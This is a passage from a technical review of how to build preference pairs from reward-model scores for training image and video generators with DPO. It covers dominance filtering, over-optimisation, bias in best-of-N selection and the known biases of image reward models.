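| Prompt match | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Visual quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
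| Amount of motion | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Preservation of objects | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Choosing pairs by total score made prompt match worse, while choosing them by the dominance rule made it better. About 72% of the pairs chosen by total score already satisfied the dominance rule, so replacing the other 28% was enough to reverse the effect. VisionReward was again the grader, but this comparison is fairer than the one with VideoScore because both sets of pairs came from VisionReward's scores.

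Motion still fell from 0.053 to 0.042 under the dominance rule, even though no positive had a lower motion score than its negative. This is probably because the rule accepts ties. If two videos tie on motion and the positive keeps its objects more intact, the generator can learn to preserve objects by moving them less. A rule that compares scores within a pair can't rule out such side effects. For motion, some researchers instead pair videos that match on their other qualities.

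The rule also became less effective when the researchers applied it at a finer level. Requiring dominance on each of 20 sub-dimensions gave a total of 4.539, and requiring it on each of the 64 questions gave 4.514, within 0.001 of the result from choosing pairs by total score. The researchers had lowered the minimum gap to keep 5,000 pairs, so the stricter versions included pairs with smaller overall differences.

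### How much data dominance discards

Four videos per prompt form six possible pairs, so the 22,000 prompts could have supplied about 132,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues kept 9,400, or about 7%. Those pairs can cover at most 9,400 prompts, so the dataset lost more than half of the prompts. In VideoDPO's experiments, losing prompts appeared to do harm even when the discarded pairs were poor.

If $K$ scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two candidates would win on all of them is

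$$2^{\,1-K}$$

which is 25% for three scores and 0.4% for nine. Real scores are correlated and often tie, so the losses are smaller, but each added score still makes the rule harder to satisfy. Drawing more candidates is the obvious remedy. For a parallel experiment on images, Xu and colleagues generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts and scored them on five dimensions. They kept 760,000 of 1.77 million possible pairs and lost fewer than 100 prompts. SDXL trained on these pairs scored 22.61 on PickScore, compared with 22.45 for a version trained on a similar number of human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. That is a good result for dominance, since PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic's judgements and had no part in choosing the synthetic pairs.

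Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, measured how much conflicting pairs harm training. They took human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and added the preferences implied by Aesthetic Score, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. Removing every pair with a conflict discarded 82% of the data. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on equally large sets of pairs and averaged the win rates from six scorers. The average was 66.7% for random pairs, 78.7% for conflict-free pairs and 59.0% for pairs with a conflict. Filtering clearly helped at a fixed number of pairs, but some of the gain may come from wider margins, because scorers are more likely to agree when one image is plainly better.

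They also proposed MCDPO, a method that keeps the conflicting pairs. During training, the generator receives the prompt and a list of which image won on each score. It can then learn from the same pair what a more attractive image looks like and, separately, what a better match to the prompt looks like. When generating, the developer specifies a win on every score. MCDPO averaged about 81%, and still reached 77.0% when trained only on conflicting pairs. Its lead over filtering is less convincing when broken down by scorer. The aesthetic win rate rose from 84.1% to 91.8%, but the CLIP win rate fell from 62.8% to 57.6%. On the two scorers that had not supplied labels, it gained 3.7 points on ImageReward and almost nothing on MPS. It also requires new components inside the generator, which filtering does not.

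Discarding pairs on which the scores disagree does the most harm when the scores measure unrelated skills. *MARBLE* (2026), which deals with online reinforcement learning, describes "specialist" samples that are excellent on one reward and ordinary on the rest. An image with perfectly spelled text may look average, and a score for text accuracy is uninformative for a picture of a cat with no text. Few samples do well on every reward. A weighted sum dilutes the training signal from a specialist, and a dominance rule may leave the specialist out, as it did with image D. *MARBLE* instead keeps the rewards separate and balances their gradients during training. A developer with offline pairs can do something similar by building a separate set for each skill from prompts that call for it.

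### When the scorers share a blind spot

Agreement among scorers is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three scorers each choose the better image 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time. All three agree on 37% of pairs, and they are right on 93% of those, so a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs gets a much cleaner dataset. If the three always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. High agreement can therefore mean that the pairs are easy or that the scorers are nearly identical, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

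Scorers that are near-copies of one another are common. The four voters in *BalancedDPO* were CLIP, two preference models trained from CLIP, and an aesthetic predictor that uses CLIP's features. If a malformed hand barely changes CLIP's features, it may barely change any of the four scores, and neither a vote nor a dominance rule will correct the label. Ensembles of reward models have still produced visible artifacts. Jang and colleagues used the same family of scorers, plus a fifth verdict from people, and acknowledge that the scorers' accuracy limits their method. Adding an object detector or a text-recognition model to such a panel is likely to help more than adding another preference model built on CLIP.

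## Training on the pairs without over-optimising the score

Early in training on preference pairs, the generator's images usually score higher and people like them better. If training continues, the score keeps climbing but people stop seeing improvement, and eventually they prefer the earlier images. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

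### Measuring the turning point in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of text responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

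They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of $n$ responses and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

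Proxy reward models with more parameters or more training data gave higher gold scores, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the safe amount of training seems to depend mainly on the reward model. But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, so any mistake it shares with the proxies would go undetected.

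In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) focus on the amount of data used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results across model sizes, label noise levels and optimisation methods.

### The same curve under DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a reward model during training. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, the parameter that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with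 those in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ was small, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The reinforcement-learning formula above also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate, so a developer cannot find its turning point by watching the loss.

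Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length explained more of the change in small models and in models held close to the reference. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on the simplest feature that separates positives from negatives. Saturated colour is about as simple a feature in images as length is in text. If the same effect occurs in images, a large $\beta$ would limit how far the generator moves but increase the share of that movement that goes into colour.

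### Evidence from image and video generators

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward-gradient method to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score alone. During training, they also tracked scores from two preference models, HPS and their own HP.

| Change from the original generator | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
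|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the training score) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

By step 200, the generator had made nearly half of its eventual gain in CLIP score, and the other two scores had barely fallen. Most of their decline came later, while the CLIP score was still rising. Those two scores also come from reward models, so this is evidence that the scores conflict, but it doesn't directly measure what people saw.

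Some of the damage may come from training that makes a flow model's predicted velocity larger, rather than from optimising the score. The model generates an image by following this velocity, which gives the direction and size of each step from noise to picture. In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with DPO and two other methods, and found that all three made the velocity 5% to 15% larger. The images had boosted contrast, over-sharpened edges and an unnatural white balance. DPO raised the PickScore from 0.768 to 0.849 on the study's scale.

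They then repeated the training with a penalty that applies only when the velocity is larger than the reference model's. The PickScore was 0.851, so the penalty did not lower it, yet one vision-language model chose the penalised version in 68% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%. A second model chose the penalised version in 47% and the ordinary one in 20%, with the rest tied. The oversized steps had apparently harmed the images without raising the score. The study has no human ratings.

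### Why selection enlarges a systematic error

Drawing more candidates makes the labels more accurate if the reward model's errors are random. An image might score too high because of a quirk in its texture, but the next prompt's winner will have a different quirk. Over thousands of pairs, these errors follow no common pattern, so the model being trained learns little from them.

A systematic error has the same direction every time. Suppose that, among candidates for one prompt, colour saturation has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, and that both follow a normal distribution. The highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates differ by 3.53 standard deviations of score on average, so the expected difference in saturation is

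$$0.3 \times 3.53 \approx 1.06 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

The positive is the more saturated image in about 78% of these pairs. With two candidates per prompt, it would be more saturated in only 60%, and the average difference in saturation would be 0.34. Raising N from 2 to 16 has therefore tripled the average difference in the training pairs.

Adding prompts doesn't help either, because the extra data makes the pattern clearer. With 10,000 pairs, the average difference of 1.06 has a standard error of about 0.014.

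Some of the difference in saturation may arise because people like somewhat richer colour. If saturation had a correlation of 0.1 with what people prefer, a perfect judge choosing the best and worst of 16 would still produce a difference of 0.35. The other 0.71 would be the reward model's bias.

### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors have a reassuring property. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score equal to the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normal, the expected quality at a given proxy score rises in a straight line, with slope

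$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

At a slope of 0.25, each extra point of score adds a quarter of a point of quality on average, so quality should still rise with the score. The researchers saw quality fall instead, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall.

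They fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. With a large enough N, some candidates will have such errors. As an invented example, suppose the score normally has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but one image in a hundred has a garish defect that raises its score above that of any ordinary image, although its true quality is two standard deviations below the average.

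| N | Positives with the defect | Average quality of the positive, without the defect in the generator | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.17 | −0.33 |

Quality is measured in standard deviations from that of an ordinary image. Drawing more candidates always helps when the defect is absent, but when it is present, quality peaks at about 8 candidates, and at 64 the positives are worse than images picked at random. The average score of the positives rises all the way down the table. Rescaling or capping the score wouldn't fix this unless it changed which image ranked first. The developer needs to draw fewer candidates or detect the defect by other means.

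### How far best-of-N selection moves from the generator

The KL divergence given earlier for best-of-N selection, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, is 1.84 nats for N = 16 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', treat this formula as exact, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that later proofs established it only as an upper bound. The actual divergence can be well below the bound when scores tie. If a reward model gives only two scores, each to half the images, and ties are broken at random, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

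The same paper proposes picking candidate $i$ as the positive with probability proportional to $\exp(r_i/\lambda)$, instead of always taking the top candidate. For the four bicycle images, which scored 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.9, this rule picks the top image 43% of the time at a temperature $\lambda$ of 1 and 75% of the time at 0.25. This would reduce the influence of rare, extreme scores but make the labels noisier. The paper's results are theoretical and don't include images.

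The bound describes the positives, but a generator trained on pairs can move further than that because DPO trains it to separate positives from negatives, not to imitate the positives. In the saturation example, the positives are on average 0.53 standard deviations more saturated than the generator's usual output. If saturation is the only trait that training can change, the DPO loss is lowest when the generator's average has risen by about $1.13/\beta$ standard deviations, which is 1.1 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.3 for $\beta = 0.5$. The second shift has a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats, well above 1.84, and would make the typical image more saturated than almost anything in the dataset.

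### What near-optimality leaves out

Gui and colleagues proved that selection is near-optimal for win rate as judged by the score, which doesn't guarantee better outputs when the score is wrong. If the score favours saturation, the proof implies that selection is a very efficient way to get saturated outputs.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead consider the true win rate. They define a reward model's pairwise error as how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary outputs of the generator. They prove that if this error is small and N is well chosen, no other way of selecting from the same kind of samples achieves a substantially higher win rate. Their theorem concerns language models that return the best of N responses to a user, but selecting the best of N also produces the positives in a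 preference dataset.

The result depends on those two conditions. The error is not small on MMRB2, the leading image benchmark, where the reward models discussed earlier misorder about 26% to 47% of pairs. Even a small error can be concentrated among the highest-scoring images. A reward model that was perfect apart from the garish defect above would misorder only 2% of ordinary pairs, yet 47% of its best-of-64 choices would have the defect. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that too large an N leads to reward hacking, and they offer a variant that penalises unlikely candidates so that performance no longer declines as N grows. A developer can't choose N well from the score alone, because the score keeps improving even when performance declines.

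### The Flow-DPO experiment

Liu and colleagues, who built VideoReward, ran one of the clearest tests of how a training setting can turn the same pairs into a better or a worse video generator. They adapted DPO to a flow model with one billion parameters. The adaptation replaces the error in the predicted noise with the error in the predicted velocity, and the two are related by

$$\lVert \text{noise error}\rVert^2 = (1-t)^2\, \lVert \text{velocity error}\rVert^2$$

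where $t$ runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives a $\beta$ that varies with the noise level, $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$. At $t = 0.5$ it is a quarter of its full value, and at $t = 0.9$ a hundredth. The researchers compared this version with one that simply keeps $\beta$ constant.

The pairs came from an existing training set and were relabelled using the plain average of VideoReward's scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, so no new candidates were sampled. VideoReward was also used to compare each trained generator's clips with the original generator's on the VideoGen-Eval prompts. The baselines were two simpler methods: fine-tuning on only the preferred clips, and reward-weighted regression, which trains on every clip but gives more weight to those with higher scores.

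| | VBench total | VBench quality | VBench semantics | Visual win rate | Motion win rate | Text win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.19 | 84.37 | 78.46 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Positives only | 82.31 | 83.13 | 79.04 | 61% | 76% | 46% |
| Reward-weighted | 82.27 | 83.19 | 78.59 | 59% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO, varying $\beta$ | 80.90 | 81.52 | 78.42 | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| DPO, constant $\beta$ | 83.41 | 84.19 | 80.26 | 91% | 81% | 68% |

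With the varying $\beta$, the generator won 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 91% on motion quality, but only 28% on text alignment. Its clips scored much higher on VideoReward's measure of visual quality, but VBench's quality score fell by almost three points and the researchers report visible artefacts, a pattern typical of reward hacking. With a constant $\beta$, the generator won 68% of comparisons on text alignment, and its VBench total rose slightly.

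The constant version has this problem too. Its win rate on visual quality was 91%, but its VBench quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, and its total score rose only because its semantic score did. VideoReward both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so its win rates almost certainly overstate the gain. The researchers also ran a human evaluation of the constant version against the original and report that it supported their findings.

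How much the varying $\beta$ hurt text alignment depended on the prompts. The text win rate was 51% on VBench's prompts and 38% on a set of difficult ones. When the researchers trained on text alignment alone, the varying $\beta$ improved it, with a win rate of 56% on VideoGen-Eval, although the constant $\beta$ did better at 65%. So a generator can learn to follow prompts with the varying $\beta$, but text alignment suffered when it was traded off against two other scores.

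Their explanation is that a small $\beta_t$ leaves the generator almost unconstrained at high noise levels, where it overfits. This is plausible but incomplete, because a small $\beta_t$ also initially weakens the training signal at those levels. They also suggest that an uneven $\beta$ trains the network unevenly, since it uses the same weights at every noise level. A constant $\beta$ did better on text alignment at every value they tried.

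*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* reports that excessive training with Flow-DPO made the clips much worse even while some scores improved. It also cautions that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to clips that people find clearly worse.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

The most direct way to limit over-optimisation is to adjust $\beta$. No single value is right, so a developer has to train with several and compare the outputs. Liu and colleagues used 500 and the worked example earlier used 20, but values from different losses aren't comparable, because they depend on how the program adds up the errors.

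It is less clear whether a stronger constraint improves results or only has the same effect as stopping training earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they thought this might depend on their settings. However, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that adjusting the penalty during DPO training of language models reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO.

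The shape of the loss also affects over-optimisation. IPO replaces DPO's loss with $(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the expression inside DPO's $\sigma$. This loss is lowest at $x = 1$, so training pulls the model back if $x$ goes higher, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as $x$ increases. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO stayed closer to its starting model than DPO did for the same $\beta$ and suffered less from over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest IPO model. CaPO's squared loss for images also has a target, but that target depends on the gap between the two images' scores.

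Another way to avoid over-optimising the score is to limit what training can change. Liu and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the generator's weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected layers. A layer's weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose width, called the rank, was 64. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the correction has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million in $W$. Liu and colleagues found that training all the parameters could degrade the model or even make it collapse. They also made only one pass through the data.

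LoRA limits the size and complexity of the change but not its direction. Making every picture more saturated is a simple change that probably fits easily within a rank of 64. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work add ordinary training on high-quality clips alongside DPO, which would at least give the generator good examples of natural colour and movement.

### When to stop

Early stopping means saving a copy of the generator at regular intervals and keeping the best one. The last copy usually gets the highest training score, and the loss is little help, so the developer has to choose using a judgement that didn't come from the score used for labelling. The first quarter of the first pass through the data is a sensible place to start looking, because the language models peaked so early.

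Ba and colleagues automated this. They collected images showing the early signs of collapse that each reward model causes, such as vertical stripes for HPS and pixelated textures for CLIP. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared new images with these examples. At step 200 it found signs of the HPS defects, so the program dropped HPS and restored the model from step 100. At step 600 the program dropped CLIP and restored the model from step 500. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and each check cost about $0.015. The method only detects kinds of damage the developer has already seen.

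Stopping early doesn't undo damage that accumulates from the start of training. Pan and colleagues compared copies of an image generator saved at iterations 160, 180 and 200 of training with NFT, one of the other two methods in their study. The copy from iteration 160 had a higher realism score than the copy from iteration 200 (0.259 versus 0.240) but a lower PickScore (0.898 versus 0.905). Training for all 200 iterations with their penalty on velocity improved both, giving a realism score of 0.274 and a PickScore of 0.910. They didn't repeat this comparison with DPO.

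### New pairs each round

Pairs go out of date as the generator changes. OnlineVPO, a video method that Liu and colleagues cite, addresses this with online DPO, which samples new pairs during training. The new pairs cover the generator's current outputs, including new defects, which an accurate reward model would penalise.

If the reward model scores the defect highly, each new round makes the problem worse, because it applies the same bias to a generator that has already absorbed it. If a generator learned to reproduce the best of 16 exactly, a second round of best-of-16 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 256 from the original generator. The bound on KL divergence would rise from 1.84 to 4.55 nats. Four rounds would be equivalent to the best of 65,536, slightly more than the largest number that Gao and colleagues tested.

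Resetting the reference model after each round makes drift from the original generator easy to miss, because each round looks like a small step. Keeping the original generator as the reference throughout, or at least measuring the total distance from it, shows how far training has moved the model. Repeated rounds are best justified when the score is hard to exploit. The counting experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which refreshed samples helped, used an object detector. With a general preference model, a developer should look at the outputs before starting each new round.

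### Reward targets for each prompt

Prompts differ in the scores that good images can reach. A plain grey wall will never look as striking as a sunset, so a generator pushed to give both the same score may add colour to the wall. Ba and colleagues argue that this is a root cause of reward hacking. Many reward-gradient methods, they point out, minimise a loss of the form

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

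where $R_k$ are the reward scores, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant that serves as the target for every prompt. For some prompts $C$ is higher than any good image can score, and the generator can only get closer to it by exploiting flaws in the reward models.

The argument is right about the danger but overstates the role of $C$, a constant that has no effect on the gradient. Lowering it would not change training. The danger comes from this loss rewarding a higher score without limit on every prompt.

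Their remedy does set a limit. Before training, they generate 50 images for each prompt and score them with several reward models. The upper Pareto frontier of those scores becomes the target for that prompt. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the smallest total distance between matched points, pairs the new images' scores with points on the frontier, and training reduces the squared distance between them. After the program drops the unreliable reward models, it takes targets from newly generated images instead, so the frontier can advance.

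With this method, 48.0% of images scored higher than the original generator's on both remaining reward models. The best alternative, training on HP alone, achieved 36.2%. Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons and to the HP-trained version's in 61%. These are good results, though both remaining reward models came from the same research group.

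The evidence that prompt-specific targets caused the improvement is much weaker. When the researchers used these targets without optimal transport, only 29.8% of images won on both scores, almost the same as the 29.5% for the best weighted sum with a common target. Dropping weak reward models, matching by optimal transport and updating the targets seem to account for most of it.

Offline pairs avoid part of the problem, because DPO compares images only within a prompt. A picture of a grey wall is compared with other pictures of grey walls, never with a sunset. But the most colourful wall can still be the preferred image, and DPO's loss sets no limit on how far training pushes the model towards colour. A developer who has already scored 16 candidates per prompt can set a limit without extra scoring by using CaPO's loss.

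## What image reward models get wrong

Best-and-worst-of-N selection amplifies any error that a reward model makes consistently, so a developer needs to know what those errors are. Some researchers look for them by scoring prepared images and checking which gets the higher score, as a developer does when labeling a pair. Others train a generator to raise the score and look at how its images change. Most of these training studies use online reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score much more strongly than one round of training on pairs, so they tend to show each error at its worst.

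### One generator trained on four rewards

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published a study that used both methods. For the training part they chose Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds a picture as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. They trained copies of the version with 1 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, all on the same prompts but with different rewards:

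- HPS, the human-preference model
- Grounding DINO, the object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

They tracked these scores and several others during training, and some rose while others fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector and prompt-match scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA (a predictor of image quality). PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains, but its images still looked over-saturated.

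With HPS alone, the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends. The study provides clear evidence that the scores conflict, but weaker evidence of how much worse people would find the images, because the curves all come from automatic scores and the researchers described the images from their own inspection.

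### From online training to fixed pairs

An experiment with offline pairs shows a milder version of the same conflict. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on the first 100,000 rows of Pick-a-Pic v2, once with the human labels and once with labels based on ImageReward's scores.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
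|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.33 | 0.173 | 5.95 | 0.2622 |
| Human labels | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.04 | 0.2650 |
| ImageReward labels | 20.45 | 0.391 | 6.10 | 0.2645 |

Compared with the human labels, the ImageReward labels produced twice the gain in ImageReward but only about a third of the gain in PickScore. PickScore probably favours the human labels because it was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic judgements. But both runs used the same images, so the difference must come from the labels. The generator learned what the labeller rewards, but no score fell below its starting level.

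Pan and colleagues compared DPO with two online methods, NFT and AWM, for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. DPO achieved about four fifths of the others' gain in PickScore. An automatic detector of AI-generated pictures rated how closely the images resembled photographs, and DPO's images scored 0.468, compared with 0.248 for NFT and 0.283 for AWM. This suggests DPO does less damage to realism, but the three generators reached different rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether DPO would keep this advantage if it trained for longer.

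### Saturated colour and hard contrast

Users who ask for an ordinary photograph usually want natural light and colour. Janus-Pro, when trained with HPS as the reward, produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but often rendered objects and their positions less accurately. Hong and colleagues attribute this to HPS giving colourful pictures higher scores.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect in the images by calculating the variance of brightness across each picture, which rises when shadows get darker and highlights get brighter. Reinforcement learning raised this variance by 24% in one setting and 46% in another, so the standard deviation rose by about 11% and 21%. The variation in colour also moved away from the original generator's. Their penalty on oversized velocity reduced both changes.

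Training on different reward models changes an image generator in different ways. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (September 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on several rewards using DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video generators. The table shows PickScore on a scale a hundred times smaller than in earlier tables. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

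| Reward used in training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 1.127 | 13.68 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.359 | 0.227 | 0.362 | 1.273 | 14.40 |
| PickScore | 0.323 | 0.239 | 0.376 | 1.162 | 12.63 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.347 | 0.228 | 0.386 | 1.263 | 14.12 |

Training on HPSv2.1 gave the pictures abnormal lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much local contrast. Training on PickScore gave them a dark overall tone, dense fine texture and blurred outlines. Training on either reward also lowered CLIPScore. When CLIPScore was added as a second reward to HPSv2.1, CLIPScore returned almost to its original level, but HPSv2.1 rose less than when it was the only reward.

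Wu and colleagues also ran a user study on 360 samples to compare DanceGRPO with their own method, RA-GRPO. During training, RA-GRPO moves some partly denoised images back a step using weaker prompt guidance, denoises them again, and trains the generator to follow the corrected path. People preferred its images in 73% of comparisons for prompt match, 69% for image quality and 68% for aesthetics. RA-GRPO also had the higher average reward, so it improved the images without lowering the score. The study compared the two training methods, not the two reward models, and the only evidence for the visual marks each reward model leaves is example images that the researchers selected.

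A fixed saturation correction would therefore not suit every dataset. Developers who label with HPSv2.1 should check the positives for glaring highlights, while those who use PickScore should check for gloom and false detail.

### Beauty in place of prompt match

A reward model can give a high score to an image that contains something the user didn't request. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 500 steps of online reinforcement learning with HPSv3 as the reward model, then asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The researchers also observed that standard reward models overemphasise bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

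Their remedy, AutoRubric-T2I, replaces the single score with the weighted yes-or-no rules described earlier. The method fits the weights to human-judged pairs, with a penalty on the weights' total size. This penalty removes weak or redundant rules by driving their weights to zero. The method then looks for pairs that the remaining rules put in the wrong order. A vision-language model identifies what the rules missed in these pairs and writes new ones, and the method fits the weights again.

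Fitting only positive rule weights worked better than allowing negative ones. Allowing negative weights hardly improved on an earlier rule-writing method, perhaps because satisfying a rule could then lower an image's score. Writing new rules from misordered pairs also worked better than writing them from random pairs. With all the changes, accuracy on MMRB2 rose from 59.1% to 62.5% using the same vision-language model and pairs from HPSv3's dataset.

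The next table shows how well the generator followed prompts after training on each reward. The TIIF and UniGenBench++ benchmarks test different kinds of instructions, such as attributes, spatial relations and text.

| Reward used in training | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
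| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules from HPSv3's pairs | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore's pairs | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

Training on HPSv3 lowered both of the generator's scores on UniGenBench++ but raised both on TIIF. Much of the gain on TIIF's short prompts came from legible text, where the score rose from 45.7 to 62.0, while the scores for spatial relations and reasoning each fell by about a point. The training therefore improved some kinds of prompt-following and worsened others. The learned rules did better than the corresponding reward model on all four scores.

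Kao and colleagues also showed 30 annotators four images for each of 20 prompts, and the annotators picked the one from the rule-trained generator 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published confidence interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what 600 independent votes would give, but because the study used only 20 prompts, the uncertainty for a new set of prompts is larger. The rules also make scoring slower, since the vision-language model has to evaluate every rule for every candidate.

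Favouring beauty conflicts most with following the prompt when the user wants something that isn't conventionally beautiful. *Position* (2025), a paper by Wenqi Marshall Guo and colleagues on what they call universal aesthetic alignment, reports that reward models penalise images that faithfully follow prompts for unusual aesthetics, and that historically significant artworks score far below AI-generated pictures. Abstract art and faces with negative expressions also received lower rewards. In a dataset labelled by such a model, the preferred image for "a grieving widow" may be the one in which she looks least sad. In the CaPO experiments, training on an aesthetic score alone similarly made the generator worse at following prompts.

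General preference labels can also be a poor guide for a developer who does want beautiful images. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues show two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People preferred the one with the better arrangement of the animals, even though the cat's leg had merged into the dog's body. DPO applies the preference to the whole image, so training on this pair would also push the generator toward the merged leg.

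The SPO method makes the two images in a pair almost identical. At each of the later denoising steps, the generator makes several candidates from the same noisy picture, and a preference model trained to judge noisy images picks the best and worst. The candidates share a layout, so they can differ only in detail. One of them, chosen at random, becomes the starting point for the next step. With SDXL, the candidates were too similar after a single step, so the researchers ran each one for several steps before choosing. SPO does little to improve how well images match the prompt. It also requires randomness at each step, which the standard sampling of flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX lacks. A developer building an offline dataset can still pair images with the same layout, but can't use the SPO procedure itself.

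### Simple scenes from detector scores

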